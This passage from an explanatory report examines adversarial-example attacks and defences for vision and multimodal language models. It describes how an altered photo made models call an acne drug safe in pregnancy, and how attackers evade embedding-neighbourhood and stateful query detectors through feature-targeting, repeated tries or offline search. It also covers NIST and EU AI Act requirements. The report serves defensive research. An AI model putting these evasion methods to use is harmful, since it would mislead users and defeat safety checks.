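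In the most dangerous example, Zhang and colleagues altered a photograph of Roaccutane, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects, to match a prenatal supplement. Five models described the drug as safe during pregnancy in all five trials, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro identified it. The attack needed a perturbation budget of 32/255 because the models could read the text on the package at smaller budgets.

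Zhang and colleagues did not test neighbourhood detectors on these images, and GeoDetect's high scores for CLIP may not carry over. GeoDetect's main tests use attacks that push an embedding away from its original position. This attack instead pulls it towards the embedding of a chosen image, much like the feature adversaries that Tramèr and colleagues recommend for attacking detectors. Zhang and colleagues also alter the image during optimisation to help the attack transfer, so the embeddings of BEYOND's altered copies might move towards the target too. The attack may therefore have some of the effects of an adaptive attack, even if the attacker has never heard of either detector.

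However, three of the models could identify the altered version by its visible noise when given it alongside the original. A detector might pick up the same noise, but it would not have the original for comparison.

Even a good detector is vulnerable to repeated attempts. An attacker can try different images on a private account and publish only one that works. If a defence stops 95% of attempts and the attempts are independent, 14 tries give the attacker a better than even chance of success. Zhang and colleagues therefore look for defences outside the model, such as cryptographic checks that tie a photograph to the camera that took it. These would reveal later changes to the file, but not a printed patch in the scene being photographed.

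### Do real attackers optimise against the detector?

The results against attackers who ignore the detector are useful only if many real attackers ignore it. Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence must withstand future attacks as well as existing ones. On this view, BEYOND's weak results under adaptive attacks at 8/255 are the ones that matter. The detection strategy is public, and once one person has written a successful attack, others can run it without understanding it.

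Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that real attackers use simple tactics. In a talk on the paper, Apruzzese (2023) reported that the team had searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harmful events involving AI, and found no evidence of incidents caused by adversarial examples. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) similarly argues that attackers are more likely to make simple, blind changes when trying to evade software that detects network intrusions, because outsiders cannot see the software's gradients or freely query it, and the features it examines constrain one another.

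An empty search result is limited evidence, since a successful attack may look like an ordinary mistake and never reach a database. Much of the evidence also comes from computer security, where criminals have easier alternatives to gradients. But the worst-case view is also incomplete. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) points out that it remains unclear how the standard test, accuracy on altered test images, relates to real deployments. The work by Zhang and colleagues weakens both positions somewhat. The attacker computes gradients, but on public models and with a method known for about ten years, so lack of access to the target offers little protection. These were researchers' demonstrations, however, not recorded crimes.

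The share of attacks that BEYOND stops depends heavily on the mix of attackers. At 8/255, it flags 93.42% of AutoAttack images and withstands 8.04% of selective attacks. It would therefore stop roughly 85% of all attacks if one in ten were adaptive, and roughly 51% if half were. The defence also affects the mix, because attackers whose simple methods stop working have a reason to switch. BEYOND's value against unaware attackers is therefore likely to be highest at first and to fall as it becomes better known.

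### Detecting the search for an attack

Some attackers cannot access a model's gradients and find an adversarial example by trial and error. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who tries random changes to a file and keeps the best one. Against an image classifier that returns only labels, such a search can take tens of thousands of very similar queries. Stateful detection stores earlier queries and looks for this pattern. Like the embedding-based detector, it uses stored neighbours, but they are past queries, and a very close one is suspicious.

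Mere similarity causes false alarms, because frames from a security camera are similar too. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, therefore use two stages. Their program first looks for queries that share a nearly identical region. For two images $x$ and $y$, the intended distance is

$$D(x,y)=\min_{x'\in S_x,\;y'\in S_y} d(x',y'),$$

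where $S_x$ and $S_y$ contain all the small windows of a fixed size in each image. Comparing every pair would be too slow, so the program samples windows at random and keeps the choice secret, which makes it harder to craft queries that only appear different. It then checks how the classifier's output probabilities change over a series of similar queries. An attacker chooses each query based on earlier results, so the probabilities should be correlated over time.

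Lee and colleagues report that the system detected up to 100% of attack sequences from four query-based attacks, with a false positive rate of at most 6%. The probabilities for ordinary camera frames may also change steadily, for example if a person walks slowly towards the camera, so the researchers' expectation that these probabilities vary independently is doubtful. Rare attacks cause the same problem as before, because if one sequence in 10,000 is an attack, a 6% false positive rate produces about 600 false alarms for each attack.

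Stateful detection also misses an attacker who searches for adversarial images elsewhere. Transfer attacks need no queries to the target until the image is ready, and someone who owns the same model of car can experiment on it in private. Stateful detection is therefore most useful for online services that see all the queries, as an addition to a detector that examines each image.

### What official texts ask for

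In March 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks and defences. It covers evasion, which includes adversarial examples, as well as attacks on training data and privacy. NIST describes it as voluntary guidance. It is meant to provide a common language for later standards and practice guides, so a developer can use it to define which attacks a detector should handle, but not to judge whether a detector performs well enough.

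Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Where appropriate, developers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks, including adversarial examples. These duties do not apply yet. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026), an amendment moved the dates for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

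Article 15 sets no minimum detection rate or maximum false alarm rate, so a developer who relies on a detector has to choose both and justify them for the intended use. The article also mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness. A system that rejects suspicious inputs needs such a plan anyway, for false alarms as well as attacks.
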